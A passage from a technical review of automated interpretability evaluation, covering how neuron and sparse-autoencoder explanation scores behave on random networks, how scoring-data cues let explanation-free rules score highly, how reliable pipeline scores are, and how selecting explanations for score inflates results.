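| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, but the SigLIP columns probably overstate its lead. The version in this study uses SigLIP to choose its explanations, so a prior from SigLIP may favor it. With the uniform prior, Oikarinen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect on either network, but the advantage of Linear Explanations over the other three methods remained significant.

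The language-model methods did no better than the simpler ones, although they can write far more detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is because the descriptions varied more in quality from neuron to neuron, and because the methods concentrated on the most strongly activating pictures, which made their explanations "overly specific". For example, if a dog neuron's strongest pictures all show beagles on grass, "beagles on grass" fits every one of them but misses most of the neuron's activity. An explainer that works only from top examples can wrongly include a detail that only the strongest examples share, or leave out a condition that they all meet.

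All the correlations are low, only partly because of the explanations themselves. Rater errors reduce the correlations, and one concept can't describe a neuron that responds to several. In a separate automated test on ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 with one concept per neuron and 0.38 with an average of 4.7 concepts. The results come only from late layers of image models. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that language-model methods might do better on dictionary features, whose strongest examples are more representative of the rest.

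### Scores for random transformers

Another kind of test changes the network but not the explanation method. If high scores are evidence that researchers have found concepts a network learned, the scores should drop when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

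They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each occurrence of a token, even a repeated one, a new random vector.

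Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on trained, random and control versions of language models and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them by fuzzing and detection. For the largest model, the fuzzing results of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's were close to chance. Detection results were similar. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference for the models on which this was tested.

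The result does not hold in every case. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are naturally sparse. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has meaning on its own, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork may be neither rare nor visible in any single move.

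A simple calculation shows how a random network can have interpretable features. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of patterns, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the patterns' directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

This is still a sparse combination of the same patterns, but with different directions. An SAE trained on the output can therefore recover patterns that were already in the text. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments, small random networks preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. The control destroys this structure at the input because its tokens have no consistent directions.

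The trained and random networks do differ in the kind of features they have. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature's entropy is zero if it responds to only one token, and about 2.3 if it responds equally to ten. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, where features responded to a wider range of words. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show this increase. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and high scores, so one explanation correctly covered many different words. In the random models, scores fell as entropy rose, a difference that the average score does not show.

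Some explanations from the random networks also seem too broad. One feature was active on the token "tasks" in each of its three strongest examples, but Llama's explanation begins "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". If the weaker activations follow the same pattern, the right explanation is "the word 'tasks'". With random negatives, the broader explanation would lose points only for the share of ordinary text that mentions jobs and responsibilities.

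A high score on a random network can therefore be correct. A feature can respond to "tasks" even if the network has never been trained, and a scorer that predicts this is right. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does something simple, passing on the structure of its input, and that the SAE may be describing this faithfully. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. However, a high average score is not enough to conclude that the features reflect something the network learned.

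### Scores for partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. An SAE has two sets of weights: the encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder contains the features' directions. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B under three restrictions:

- Frozen Decoder: the directions are random and never change.
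- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

For the interpretability test, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each SAE trained on a middle layer of Gemma. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each feature from up to 15 strongly activating passages. It then used the explanation to predict whether the feature would activate on each of 100 passages, made up of 50 new activating passages and 50 random ones, so chance accuracy was 0.50. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for its Soft-Frozen version (the paper's summary gives 0.87). Soft-Frozen features had explanations such as "words expressing kindness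 and positive traits of individuals".

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that features can be interpretable without meaningful learning. The Soft-Frozen result supports this only weakly, because those features are not very random. Detection scores depend on when a feature is active, and the encoder that controls this was still trained. The directions could also change somewhat. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space.

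The Frozen Encoder is the better test of random features, and it scored much lower, with only about 30% of its features above 0.7 accuracy. That is still far more than chance would produce, because a judge guessing on 100 passages has a standard deviation of five percentage points, which puts 0.7 four standard deviations above chance. But Gemma itself was trained and produces similar activations for similar text, so even a random direction will sometimes respond to a recognizable kind of text. The experiment shows that a fair number of features can pass a detection test even when the encoder weights are untrained, but not that they do as well as trained features.

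The restricted SAEs also seem somewhat worse than the fully trained ones on other measures. When a single feature was used to detect a concept such as sentiment, the fully trained SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.72 and the best restricted version reached 0.69. Across layers, models and restrictions, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 such comparisons, and in 20 of 30 on a test of editing the model's factual answers. Korznikov and colleagues ran these tests with three random seeds but ran the interpretability test only once, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 has no error bar.

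A synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues gives more direct evidence that an SAE can look successful while missing the true features. They built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The experiment used no text, so it did not test explanations. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

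### Bad explanations and unlearned features

Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues test whether descriptions of neurons in trained networks are accurate, while Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues test whether a good score is evidence that training produced the feature. The usual scores mix these two questions, and Paulo and Belrose point out that this makes it hard to separate an explanation's quality from the feature's interpretability. A low score may come from a poor explainer or from a neuron that no sentence could describe. A high average may mean that the explanations are good, that the features are simple, or that cues in the scoring data revealed the answers.

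The two problems need different remedies. The explanation "days of the week" is inaccurate for the trained network's neuron. Testing it on sentences that mention a day without "on" would reveal the error, but a comparison with a random network would not, because the same explainer can make the same kind of mistake there. For the random network's "tasks" feature, the explanation "the word 'tasks'" could have perfect precision and recall, in which case a better test would not lower its score. Only a comparison with a trained network could show that the feature does not depend on training.

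## How scoring data and pipeline choices change the score

An explanation can get a high score even if the scorer ignores it, because the way researchers build the scoring passages can give away the answers. Chen found simple rules that outscore language models on public scoring data without using the explanation or the words in the passages. A feature's score can also change with the choice of passages, explainer and wording. When Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features with different choices, they often got very different results.

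### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it depends only on how a pipeline constructs its scoring items, meaning each token's position, whether it is marked, and which passage it belongs to. One such rule is "Accept the passage if its middle token is marked." Chen searched for these rules in data from Neuronpedia, EleutherAI's delphi library, SAEBench and OpenAI's 2023 release, and found three cues that such rules can use.

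The position cue comes from cropping. Neuronpedia's stored examples for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, cut around the feature's strongest activation. Across 500 randomly chosen features, the activation peaks on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3% of the activating passages. A "simulator" that always predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gets an average simulation score of 0.73 on these passages.

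Each feature has 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages. If the feature activated only on the middle token of each activating passage, and always equally strongly, the rule would get a correlation of 0.89, because it would be wrong only on the middle tokens of the five non-activating passages. The rule scores lower on real features because their activations vary in strength and spread to neighboring tokens.

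Cropping also affects fuzzing. The peak always passes Neuronpedia's 30% threshold for marking tokens, so an activating passage almost always has its middle token marked. In the negative examples, the code places the marks at random but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every negative example, almost never in the middle. Accepting a passage whenever its middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that scored these passages for Neuronpedia.

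The number of marks is another cue. Each negative example gets as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages. The activating passages have marks only on tokens above the 30% threshold, so they have fewer marks on average (1.9 compared with 3.6). A rule that accepts every passage except those with exactly as many marks as the negatives scores 0.969.

The third cue is passage order in OpenAI's top-and-random sets, which list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Chen's rule predicts activity on every token of those five passages and no activity on the other passages.

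| Scoring data | Explanation-free rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi fuzzing, default settings | 25th token is not marked | 0.978 | not measured |
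| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | First five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores here are balanced accuracies, and the simulation scores are correlations.

The 0.979 depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the code, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked. Chen had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used, and a wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in the negative examples. If those positions were spread evenly, a negative example with 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would have its middle token marked about a fifth of the time, and the rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would score higher on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A wrong guess would not affect the rule that counts marks, because that rule does not use their positions.

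The sequence-order result is limited in a different way, because Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 also cannot have used this cue, since it never saw the order of the passages. The rule still shows how much of the simulation score depends on knowing which passages are active. With that information alone, it outscores GPT-4's predictions for individual tokens on 287 of the 400 neurons Chen sampled.

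Removing one cue can leave others in place. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the peak activation can fall anywhere, and the middle-token rule scores only 0.552 on them. The number of marks still reveals the answers, although this result comes from only 12 features. By default, delphi no longer centers its passages, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every negative example and in only 4.3% of activating ones. Chen also found that delphi uses the same random seed to select passages for the explainer and the scorer, so the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 activating test passages for each feature.

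SAEBench centers its passages too, but it uses detection, so there are no marks for a rule to read.

Chen derives a limit on what any rule that reads only the marks can achieve:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

Here $D$ is the largest difference between the two groups of passages in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. If 97% of activating passages and 1% of negative examples have the middle token marked, $D$ is at least 0.96 and a rule can reach 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, $D$ is zero and no such rule can beat chance. Giving each negative example the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage would make the distributions match. Chen has not yet built or tested such a set.

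### Separating passages from tokens

The success of the sequence-order rule raises the question of how much of a simulation score comes from picking the right passages and how much from picking the right tokens. The answer comes from splitting each activation's distance from the overall mean into two parts:

$$a_{st} - \bar{a} = (a_{st} - \bar{a}_s) + (\bar{a}_s - \bar{a})$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, and $\bar{a}_s$ is the mean for that passage. The predictions split the same way. Within each passage, the token deviations add up to zero, so all products of a token part and a passage part cancel. What remains is the formula introduced earlier for the effect of topic-only explanations, a within-passage term plus a between-passage term:

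$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_b\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

As before, $v$ and $\hat v$ are the shares of the variation that come from differences between passages.

In the earlier weather example, the simulator scored 0.93 on a sentence about rain and snow combined with an unrelated sentence about a committee. Differences between the two sentences account for 3/17 of the variation in the activations and 27/103 of the variation in the predictions. The within-passage part of the score is 0.717 and the between-passage part is 0.215, so most of the score comes from identifying "rain" and "snow". A simulator that predicted the same positive value for every word of the weather sentence and zero for every word of the committee sentence would score $\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{3/17} \approx 0.42$ without identifying either word.

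For the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this ceiling of $\sqrt{v}$ averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160.

The split also changes how to interpret comparisons between simulators. Chen ran these neurons through Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Jev's pooled score was 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. Of that lead, 0.027 came from between passages and 0.010 from within them, so someone choosing a simulator by the pooled score would have preferred Jev mainly because it was better at telling active passages from inactive ones. Jev had no lead on rank correlation, which gives less weight to a few very high activations.

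### Scores without the position cue

A rule's success shows that the data allow the shortcut, but it doesn't prove that any language model takes it. A more direct check is to give the scorer the explanation of a different feature. The score should barely change if the scorer relies on cues, and fall to near zero if it uses the explanation. Paulo and colleagues had earlier shuffled explanations in this way as a baseline for their intervention scores.

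Chen also ran this control on new passages that lack the position cue. For 49 of the GPT-2 small features, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak fell at a random position, and added an equal number of random passages. Always predicting activity on the middle token scored 0.003 on this set. Predicting it at the best fixed position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015.

Jev scored 0.331 on the new passages with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages, so Jev mostly used the explanations to pick out tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, with OpenAI's original all-at-once prompt, scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The large drop with shuffled explanations is a clear sign that both models used the explanations.

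Llama's result is less impressive against a tougher baseline. A rule that uses the true activations to pick the best fixed position for each feature scores 0.171. Llama beat it on only 25 of 49 features, while Jev beat it on 38. No real scorer has the true activations, but the comparison still suggests that chance can affect the score a lot when each feature has ten passages.

Removing the crop was not enough to build clean passages. Chen first joined four of Neuronpedia's snippets into longer passages, but the peaks moved to the middle of each snippet, and a rule that used those positions scored 0.496. The activations also depend on a special token that marks the beginning of a text. When Chen left it out, the first real word accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's. Adding the token raised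 the correlation to 0.98.

### Whether the cue changes the ranking

Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's cropped snippets and 0.331 on the new passages, with lower scores for 44 of 49 features. The position cue may explain some of this drop, but the new passages are also nearly four times as long and include more non-activating text.

A uniform increase would make the scores look better without changing which features rank highest. Chen preregistered a test of the ranking, fixing the method and the criteria for each conclusion before the analysis. If the cue determined the ranking, Jev's scores on the snippets should follow the middle-token rule's scores more closely than they follow Jev's own scores on the new passages.

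The opposite happened. The Spearman correlation was 0.51 with the middle-token rule and 0.73 with the scores on the new passages. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so Chen concludes that the test did not show the cue reordering features, which is weaker than showing that the cue doesn't reorder them. Chen also ran the same test on artificial rankings, where it detected harm only when the cue made up at least 60% of the mixture that produced the scores, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

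The stored fuzzing answers support the same conclusion, but the data are very limited. For each of three language models, the middle-token cue and the correct answer disagreed in only 16 passages. The models rejected all five negative examples with a marked middle token and accepted nine or ten of the eleven activating passages without one, so they seem to have judged the words rather than the position of the marks. It is harder to rule out that they relied on the number of marks, because they tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks also worked well. However, the models and the counting method could both do better on features with sharp, isolated activations.

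Chen also tested the choice that matters most for optimization, picking the best of several explanations for one feature. The test covered 49 features with 105 explanations in total, at least two for each. For 36 of the features, the explanation that scored highest on the snippets also scored highest on the new passages. But when Chen split a single set of passages in half, the top-scoring explanation differed between the halves 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as it differed between the two sets. With so few passages, the scorer could not reliably identify the best explanation on either set, so the effect of the cue remains unknown.

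Training a scorer on passages with cues is riskier. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from Neuronpedia's snippets and explanations, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The score of the network trained with explanations fell by 63% on the new passages. Much of what it had learned was evidently about snippets in general and helped little on other text.

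### Repeating the pipeline

Cues push scores in a consistent direction. Van der Ben and colleagues studied how much scores vary when a researcher makes different but equally reasonable choices. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash scored every explanation. They varied four things:

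- the source of the text: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code
- the random draw of ten passages from a feature's 100 most strongly activating ones
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the scorer rates how well each passage fits the explanation, and the score measures how consistently passages that fit have higher activations than those that do not.

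Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score in each repetition, while an ICC of 0 means a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good.

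| What varies | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
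| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Simulation scores have no measurable reliability across random draws. For example, the explainer gave a Pythia feature that responds to algebra the same explanation in three of the five draws: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time.

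Ordinary sampling noise explains only part of this variation. The average simulation score over all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, even though chance differences between features should mostly cancel in an average over more than 200 of them. The draws also fell in the same order for Apertus, with each average within 0.07 of the Pythia value, so something about each draw must have affected all features in both models. Perhaps the code selected passages of the same ranks for every feature. The published prompt is also unusual because it has the simulator predict one number per text, whereas OpenAI's method has it predict one for each token. Standard simulation scores may therefore be more stable than these ICCs suggest.

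A shift that affects every feature equally lowers the ICC for draws but doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking is worth checking separately. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each pair of runs and divided the overlap by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation, the overlap between draws was 0.8 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 times chance on Apertus. With about 240 features, two random lists of ten share fewer than one feature on average, so a researcher who repeated the draw would get an almost entirely different top ten to study. For detection, paraphrasing the explanations while keeping the passages fixed gave an overlap of 43 times chance on Pythia, or about nine features out of ten.

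Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable metric overall. Its scores are stable when the explainer or wording changes, but not when the passages change, and fuzzing is more reliable across draws of passages. With ten activating and ten random passages, each answer changes a detection score by five percentage points, which is about the standard deviation of the scores.

Fuzzing is the only score that is unreliable even when an explanation's wording changes but its meaning stays the same. The average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so the likely cause is a weak signal. When a scorer is nearly guessing, its scores show almost no consistent differences between features, and the ICC depends on those differences. Fuzzing worked much better for Paulo and colleagues, so these results are evidence against this version of it, but not necessarily against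 the method.

The source of the text is a special case because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. On Wikipedia, one Pythia feature got the explanation "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions", with a simulation score of 0.69. On code, it got a description of computer viruses, with a score of 0.79. Each explanation is too narrow for the feature as a whole, but the scores don't reflect this because the scoring passages came from the same source as the explainer's examples. Subject matter probably doesn't explain all the differences between sources, since scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

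Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures. They divided the variance in scores among the four pipeline choices and the architecture, leaving out differences between features. The architecture accounted for 3% or less of the variance, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% (the paper's text gives 11%). For simulation, the random draw accounted for about half and the source of the text for nearly 40%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies. Replacing web text with computer code is a large change, while the three architectures may produce features of similar quality. Even so, the result is a problem for comparing scores between papers, since papers rarely use the same pipeline.

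### Stable averages and unstable features

Averaging over many features can remove most of the noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated SAEBench's detection test five times on each of four SAEs. With 1,000 features per run, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.003 to 0.004 across runs. Chanin estimates that a difference of about 0.016 between two SAEs, each scored once under the same settings, is large enough to be reliable.

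Scores for individual features can still have large errors. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.002 to 0.003. If errors are independent across features, the error for one feature is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as large, or roughly 0.06 to 0.09. That is about one changed answer per feature in SAEBench's 14-passage test.

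Even a steady average score may not separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and the detection score was not one of them. In another test, an SAE with random weights scored 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained one. The gap is real, but a judge would score at least 0.694 by always answering "no". Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomized models, which would make such scores easier to interpret.

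### Noise, cues and the highest score

When scores are noisy, the highest of several scores tends to overstate the quality of the explanation that received it. If ten equally good explanations are each scored with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 0.06, the highest score will be about 0.09 above the true value on average, because the expected maximum of ten standard normal errors is 1.54. Rescoring the selected explanation on new passages would remove this bias.

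Multiplying a feature's advantage over the average score by the ICC gives a rough estimate of the advantage it will keep when rescored. For detection across draws on Pythia, the ICC is 0.18, so a feature that scores 0.10 above average on one draw is expected to score only 0.018 above average on the next.

Noise can hide the small penalty for broad explanations, even though it doesn't systematically favor them. In the earlier example, "stop" scored less than half a percentage point below the accurate explanation on balanced accuracy. With errors of several percentage points, choosing between the two by score is close to random. Averaging over more passages helps, although the number needed may be large.

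Adding passages does not remove a cue, because every new passage contains it. If the cue raises the scores of all explanations of a feature equally, the best explanation still ranks first, and the only error is that the reported scores are too high. Comparisons between features or SAEs are less reliable, since a feature with one sharp peak in each passage may benefit more from centered crops than a feature with several. A cue could also favor vague explanations if the scorer relies on it when the wording gives too little guidance. Chen's few conflicting passages show no sign of this for the position cue, but nobody has tested for it with deliberately vague explanations.

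Top-and-random sampling can favor the wrong explanation even when the scorer uses no shortcut. Suppose one explanation helps a simulator pick out tokens within passages about as well as GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.14, but doesn't help it tell which passages are active. A second explanation describes the topic of the active passages, which identifies them perfectly but doesn't help the simulator pick out tokens within them. At the average $\sqrt{v}$ for OpenAI's neurons, the first explanation would score about 0.14 and the second about 0.29.

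## What happens when explanations are selected or trained for the score

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it measured once people pursue it as a goal. Selecting or training neuron explanations for a high score should therefore eventually raise the score without making the explanations more accurate. Given the biases of simulation and detection, the explanations will most likely become broader. Detecting this requires a second measure not used in the optimization, ideally one of precision. Most studies that optimize explanations don't include such a measure.

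### Tuning the pipeline

In the mildest form of optimization, researchers try several versions of a pipeline and keep the one with the best average score. Paulo and colleagues did this for the choice of passages shown to the explainer, testing three methods on more than 500 features. They drew passages at random from all those that activate the feature, in equal numbers from each decile of activation strength, or only from those that activate it most strongly. The table gives the median scores.

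| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest passages only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Explanations written from passages sampled across the whole activation range scored higher on fuzzing and detection than explanations written from only the most strongly activating passages, because they also covered weaker activations. Their recall was higher, but they produced more false positives on non-activating passages. Paulo and colleagues describe some of them as "too broad".

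Balanced accuracy rises whenever recall gains more percentage points than the false positive rate, even if precision falls. Suppose a change to the pipeline raises recall from 50% to 60% and the false positive rate from 3% to 6%. Balanced accuracy improves from 0.735 to 0.77, but for a feature that is active on 1% of passages, precision falls from 14% to 9%.

In one example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer shown only the passages that most strongly activated a feature described it as the concept of a buffer, as in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. When shown passages from the whole range of activation, it described words for separation, such as "buffers, zones, or cushions", along with "buff" and "Buffy". The second explanation raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Much of that gain probably reflects a better explanation, because the first one misses "Buffy".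 But the feature may well respond to the letters "buff" and not to cushions. Random passages seldom mention cushions, so including them by mistake would barely lower the score.

The other feature responds to descriptions of food, especially leftovers. The explainer identified this when given the strongest passages, and its explanation scored 0.89 on detection. When given passages from the whole range of activations, it described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation scored 0.54 on detection because it fits almost any sentence.

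The best setting also depends on the scoring passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that showing the explainer only the strongest passages would no longer be a disadvantage if the test also used only the strongest passages. OpenAI tuned its method on top-and-random scores, and Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found strongly activating examples more effective than random ones. The embedding scores in the table also favor the strongest passages. Tuning the explainer's examples may therefore produce broader or narrower explanations, depending on which score is used.

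Lee and colleagues had already tuned the prompt's wording in 2023 by comparing the simulation scores of five formats. The plain-text format described earlier raised GPT-3.5's average on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With only five prompts and averages over hundreds of neurons, this gain is unlikely to be luck. They also checked the explanations in two other ways. They rated GPT-3.5's explanations higher with the new format, and they tested the format on OpenAI's 19 "neuron puzzles", which are artificial activation patterns with known answers. The new format's explanations were slightly closer to those answers, but with so few puzzles the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Neither check measured precision on new text.

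### Revising explanations

OpenAI raised its scores with a revision step in which GPT-4 tests an explanation against possible counterexamples. This is a stronger form of optimization, because it changes each neuron's explanation. Revision should improve precision, since a counterexample is often a text that fits the explanation but leaves the neuron inactive. However, the score barely rises with that improvement. In the earlier example, narrowing "stop" to "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" would raise the correlation only from 0.99 to 1 when half of the passages are activating. A reported gain in score therefore doesn't show how much revision narrowed overly broad explanations, and it may come mostly from other corrections.

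The published explanations had been through this kind of refinement, yet *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* still found an average precision of only 0.64 among the highest-scoring ones. Revision evidently did not remove the problem. It may have reduced it, but showing that would require comparing the same explanations before and after revision.

### Picking the best of many

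A simpler method, known as best-of-k sampling, is to generate many explanations for each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce used it in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to describe all 458,752 neurons in the main layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They generated separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations, for about five cents per neuron.

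For each description, the explainer wrote 25 candidates from varying sets of 10 to 20 strongly activating passages. A simulator then scored each candidate on 25 held-out passages, 20 of them strongly activating and five random. Choi and colleagues included the random passages to penalize broad descriptions, but five are too few to do this reliably. If a description wrongly covers 1% of all passages, there is a 95% chance that none of the five is a passage it wrongly covers.

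Selection removed some bad explanations. For example, one neuron is active on word fragments such as "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB". A candidate explanation that listed such fragments scored 0.86, while one about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01. The second is vague and wrong, and a single attempt at an explanation could easily have produced it.

To make so much scoring practical, Choi and colleagues trained a small simulator on real activations. They trained its first version on randomly chosen candidates, used that version to rank more candidates, and trained the final version on the top-ranked ones. They warn that such a simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and may then give higher scores to descriptions that people find less useful.

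A larger model without that training served as a second simulator, to check whether the automated descriptions' lead depended on quirks of the trained one. On a separate test set of 100 neurons, the trained simulator gave the automated descriptions an average of 0.61 and a human expert's descriptions 0.55. The untrained simulator gave them 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions led by about a tenth of the human's score in both cases, so their lead does not depend on those quirks. The expert could also see scores and revise, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron, so both sets of descriptions were optimized for the score. Both evaluations used mostly strongly activating passages, and neither measured precision on text chosen to expose false positives.

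Choi and colleagues then used distillation, which trains a model to produce the highest-scoring descriptions directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the fine-tuned model needed 50 attempts to match the score the original reached with 150. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this explainer's descriptions, and it scored slightly higher. If a certain kind of wording raises the score, distillation teaches the explainer to use it, even for neurons whose descriptions nobody has scored.

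Choi and colleagues tried the descriptions in a tool for steering the model, then called for a precision-based score because users need to know about related contexts where a feature doesn't matter.

### How selection inflates the winner's score

The highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, and Lee and colleagues saw a version of this effect when they used GPT-4 as the explainer. OpenAI's original prompt did best on neurons chosen for their high published scores, which came from the same explainer and prompt, but it had no advantage on randomly chosen neurons.

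A simple model separates luck from the other reasons for a high score. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true quality, a bias that rewards something other than quality (such as breadth), and random noise. If the three are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the best of $k$ candidates beats the average score by

$$c_k\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

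where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.97 for $k = 25$. On average, this lead divides among quality, bias and noise in proportion to their variances.

For example, suppose the standard deviations are 0.10 for quality and 0.05 each for bias and noise. The top score among 25 candidates is then about 0.24 above the average. About 0.16 of that comes from better quality, 0.04 from bias and 0.04 from noise.

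Rescoring the winning explanation on new passages removes only the part of its score that came from luck. Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons, found that scores fell by 0.04 on average, and concluded that overfitting is not a major problem. This is good evidence that the descriptions were not fitted to a particular set of passages. But it doesn't show whether the descriptions are too broad or too narrow, because the test set has the same mix of passages as the validation set, so the same mistakes raise the score on both.

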